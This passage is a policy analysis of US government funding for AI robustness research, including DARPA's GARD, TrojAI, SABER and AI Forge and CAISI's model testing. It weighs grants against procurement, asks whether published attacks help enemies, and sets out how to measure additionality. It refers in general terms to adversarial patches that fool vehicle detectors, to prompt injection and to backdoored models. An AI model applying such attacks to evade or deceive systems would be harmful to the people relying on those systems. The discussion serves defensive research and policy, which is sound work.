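Congress has already told the Pentagon, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, to adopt a policy on AI-specific security threats, including model tampering and prompt injection. The act also asked for a framework of security requirements for AI suppliers, which the Pentagon would write into its contracts. These provisions make suppliers bear much of the cost at first, but suppliers will probably try to recover it through higher prices.

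The government can't obtain a defence by requiring it if nobody knows how to build it. If the Pentagon required 95 percent robust accuracy against faint adversarial noise, even the best published model for thumbnail photographs would fail, because it reaches only 74 percent. Companies would then refuse to bid or choose an easy test.

Procurement is not necessarily cheaper than a grant when the research still has to be done. Suppose a new defence needs $5 million of work and has a 20 percent chance of success. A company that is paid only if it succeeds must expect a sale price of at least $25 million to break even on average. A government that funds the work by grant spends $5 million on each attempt and, on average, $25 million for each success. The average cost is the same, but with a grant the government carries the risk and can require publication, so that other suppliers benefit too.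 With a purchase, the company would probably charge extra for the risk and keep the method to itself, but the government would get a working product and pay nothing for failures.

Letting courts make suppliers pay for harm that a reasonable defence would have prevented would, in theory, cost the government even less. But Congress would first have to weaken the legal protection that military contractors have, and victims would have to prove what caused the harm. After a battle, it may be impossible to prove that a detector missed a tank because of an adversarial pattern rather than smoke.

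Government testing is a cheaper complement to all of these. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, including in classified settings. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards for thorough testing. The agreements are voluntary, so a company could withdraw. But testing gives companies some reason to do the research themselves, because buyers who know how models perform under attack can favour the better ones.

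### Does publishing help the enemy?

GARD's tools include a large library of attacks that anyone can download, and the AI Forge organisers encourage permissive open-source licences. Critics can reasonably ask why taxpayers should fund software that a Russian engineer can use.

The usual reply is that defenders also need the attacks, for adversarial training and testing. Enemies can also find attacks elsewhere. CSET noted in its summary of Lohn's primer that attack code had already spread widely, and Chinese universities publish attacks too. An enemy would probably learn little from one more paper about patches on a public detector, but could learn a great deal from a paper about the weaknesses of the detector on a particular drone. This is a good reason for SABER's secrecy.

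Published defences can also help an enemy. The United States might want to deceive Chinese or Russian detectors in a war, and an open-source defence would make that harder. CSET concluded that the benefits of such attacks often don't outweigh their drawbacks. If so, the United States loses little by publishing defences. A planner who disagrees should want more classified research.

Secrecy weakens the economic case for public funding, which depends partly on many users benefiting from the same result. A classified method for training detectors reaches only a few contractors, and outside researchers cannot try to break it. Many published defences have failed against adaptive attacks, so the armed force would need very good attackers of its own to test the method.

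### The record so far

By 2026 the US government had funded research on these defences for more than seven years, but it's hard to name a fielded system that is demonstrably safer as a result. DARPA hasn't published GARD's scores against its targets. The final report on TrojAI calls large language models a security crisis. In 2020 CSET wrote that defenders "appear to be losing" and warned that new defences might bring only a short-term advantage.

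Publicly funded research has nevertheless made some progress. The model that still led RobustBench's best-known test in June 2026 came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the US government funds, though it scored only about three points higher than the previous year's leader. TrojAI produced detectors that work on at least some kinds of backdoor, and a realistic picture of where those detectors fail.

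Research can be a good investment even if its chance of success is low. In the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, a successful attack costs society $250 million. Research that made each dollar of defence ten times as effective would cut society's total expected cost, including defence spending, from $13.1 million to $4.4 million per system. A $40 million programme with a one in ten chance of achieving this would break even if there were about 46 such systems.

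That calculation assumes the improvement lasts. If attackers get around the new method within months, most of the benefit disappears and the government has to pay again. So the repeated failure of published defences is a more serious objection than the small number of successes. This objection is strongest against funding another filter that only its designers have tested. It is weaker against funding better tests, which keep some value when a particular defence fails, and proofs, which hold as long as the attacker stays within their assumptions.

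### Using less AI

An armed force can also protect itself by not relying on a model where an enemy could benefit from fooling it. CSET advised policymakers to decide case by case when a system is safe enough to deploy, and expected robustness to come mainly from the wider system, through redundant components and human oversight. An armed force could use a detector to help choose which footage an analyst watches first, but not to declare a road safe without human review. This approach needs no scientific breakthrough and works against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

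A force that doesn't use a model gives up whatever the model would have contributed. People also miss tanks, and a force that checks everything by hand may lose to one that doesn't. In its challenge on continual learning, DARPA takes the position that the operational benefits of such learning outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to solve the security problems that follow.

Pentagon policy increasingly favours speed. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with the goal of giving the military the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He judged moving too slowly to be a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that don't reliably do what their users intend. A 12-month AI Forge project that starts at the end of 2026 won't produce results until the end of 2027, too late to influence how the Pentagon deploys models this year.

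DARPA hypothesises that work on robustness, interpretability and control will speed up the adoption of AI, which could offset the benefit of better defences. Suppose these defences halve the chance that an attack on any one system succeeds, and the Pentagon then fields three times as many systems because it trusts them more. If the enemy attacks each system as often as before, the number of successful attacks rises by half. The extra systems might still be worth having, but the research would not have reduced the total harm from attacks.

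Limits are therefore most useful as a stopgap for the riskiest uses while defences are weak. They would also make research more valuable if officials agreed in advance which test results would let them lift a limit. A supplier now gains little from passing a hard test, because the Pentagon is in a hurry to deploy anyway.

### What would show that the money made a difference

Even a successful programme may have paid for something that would have happened anyway. Additionality is the part of a funded result that happened only because of the public money. To measure it, an evaluator has to estimate what researchers and companies would have done without the funding.

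The four programmes described earlier differ a good deal in this respect. The entries below are judgements, because nobody has published an evaluation that settles them.

| Programme | Might have existed anyway | Probably needed public money |
|---|---|---|
| GARD | The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM started before the programme | Armory's test scenarios and the link to the Pentagon's own test tools |
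| TrojAI | Some methods of finding backdoors | More than 19,000 test models and blind tests on them |
| Learning with Less Labels | General methods, such as those from Meta and Google | Comparisons under strict limits on labels |
| SABER | Very little | Attacks on working military vehicles |

The work that needed public money was probably mostly testing. Companies seem willing to invent methods, which can bring them money or prestige, but they have less reason to build thousands of corrupted models for other people to try to detect. The programmes' headline goals were mostly new defences and new learning methods, and it is harder to show that these would not have been developed without public money.

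DARPA compared GARD's defences with an existing defence. If that baseline is several years old when the programme ends, GARD gets credit for advances that other people made in the meantime. A fairer baseline would be the best defence that researchers without public funding had produced by the end of the programme, with the same adaptive attackers trying to break both. TrojAI's open leaderboard came close to this because outside teams could take part, but too few did.

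An evaluator can also compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost. Howell, Rathje and colleagues did this for a US Air Force programme that funds small companies. When the Air Force let companies propose their own ideas, winning made them more likely to attract private investment and further defence contracts. When it specified narrowly what it wanted, winning had no measurable effect on either. The companies were developing products, so the result may not apply to university research, but it suggests that a programme's design can matter as much as its budget.

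AI Forge is well suited to such a comparison, because a council ranks the proposals and more than 100 universities can apply in each round. DARPA could follow the teams that narrowly missed funding for a few years and count how many found other money and did the project. But the program makes few awards, so the estimate would be imprecise. If three of six such teams went ahead, the best estimate would be that half of the funded work would not have happened without DARPA's money, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the share going ahead would run from 12 to 88 percent. If 30 of 60 teams went ahead over several years, the interval would run from 37 to 63 percent.

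DARPA plans to judge AI Forge partly by whether it creates a lasting partnership with shared tools, common standards and credible benchmarks, but such a partnership could last without producing any defence that withstands attack. A more informative measure would be how many of the funded defences still work after a year of attacks by people DARPA pays to break them, compared with defences from the losing teams and from companies. The organisers would have to arrange this before the first awards, because a university that loses has no obligation to report back.
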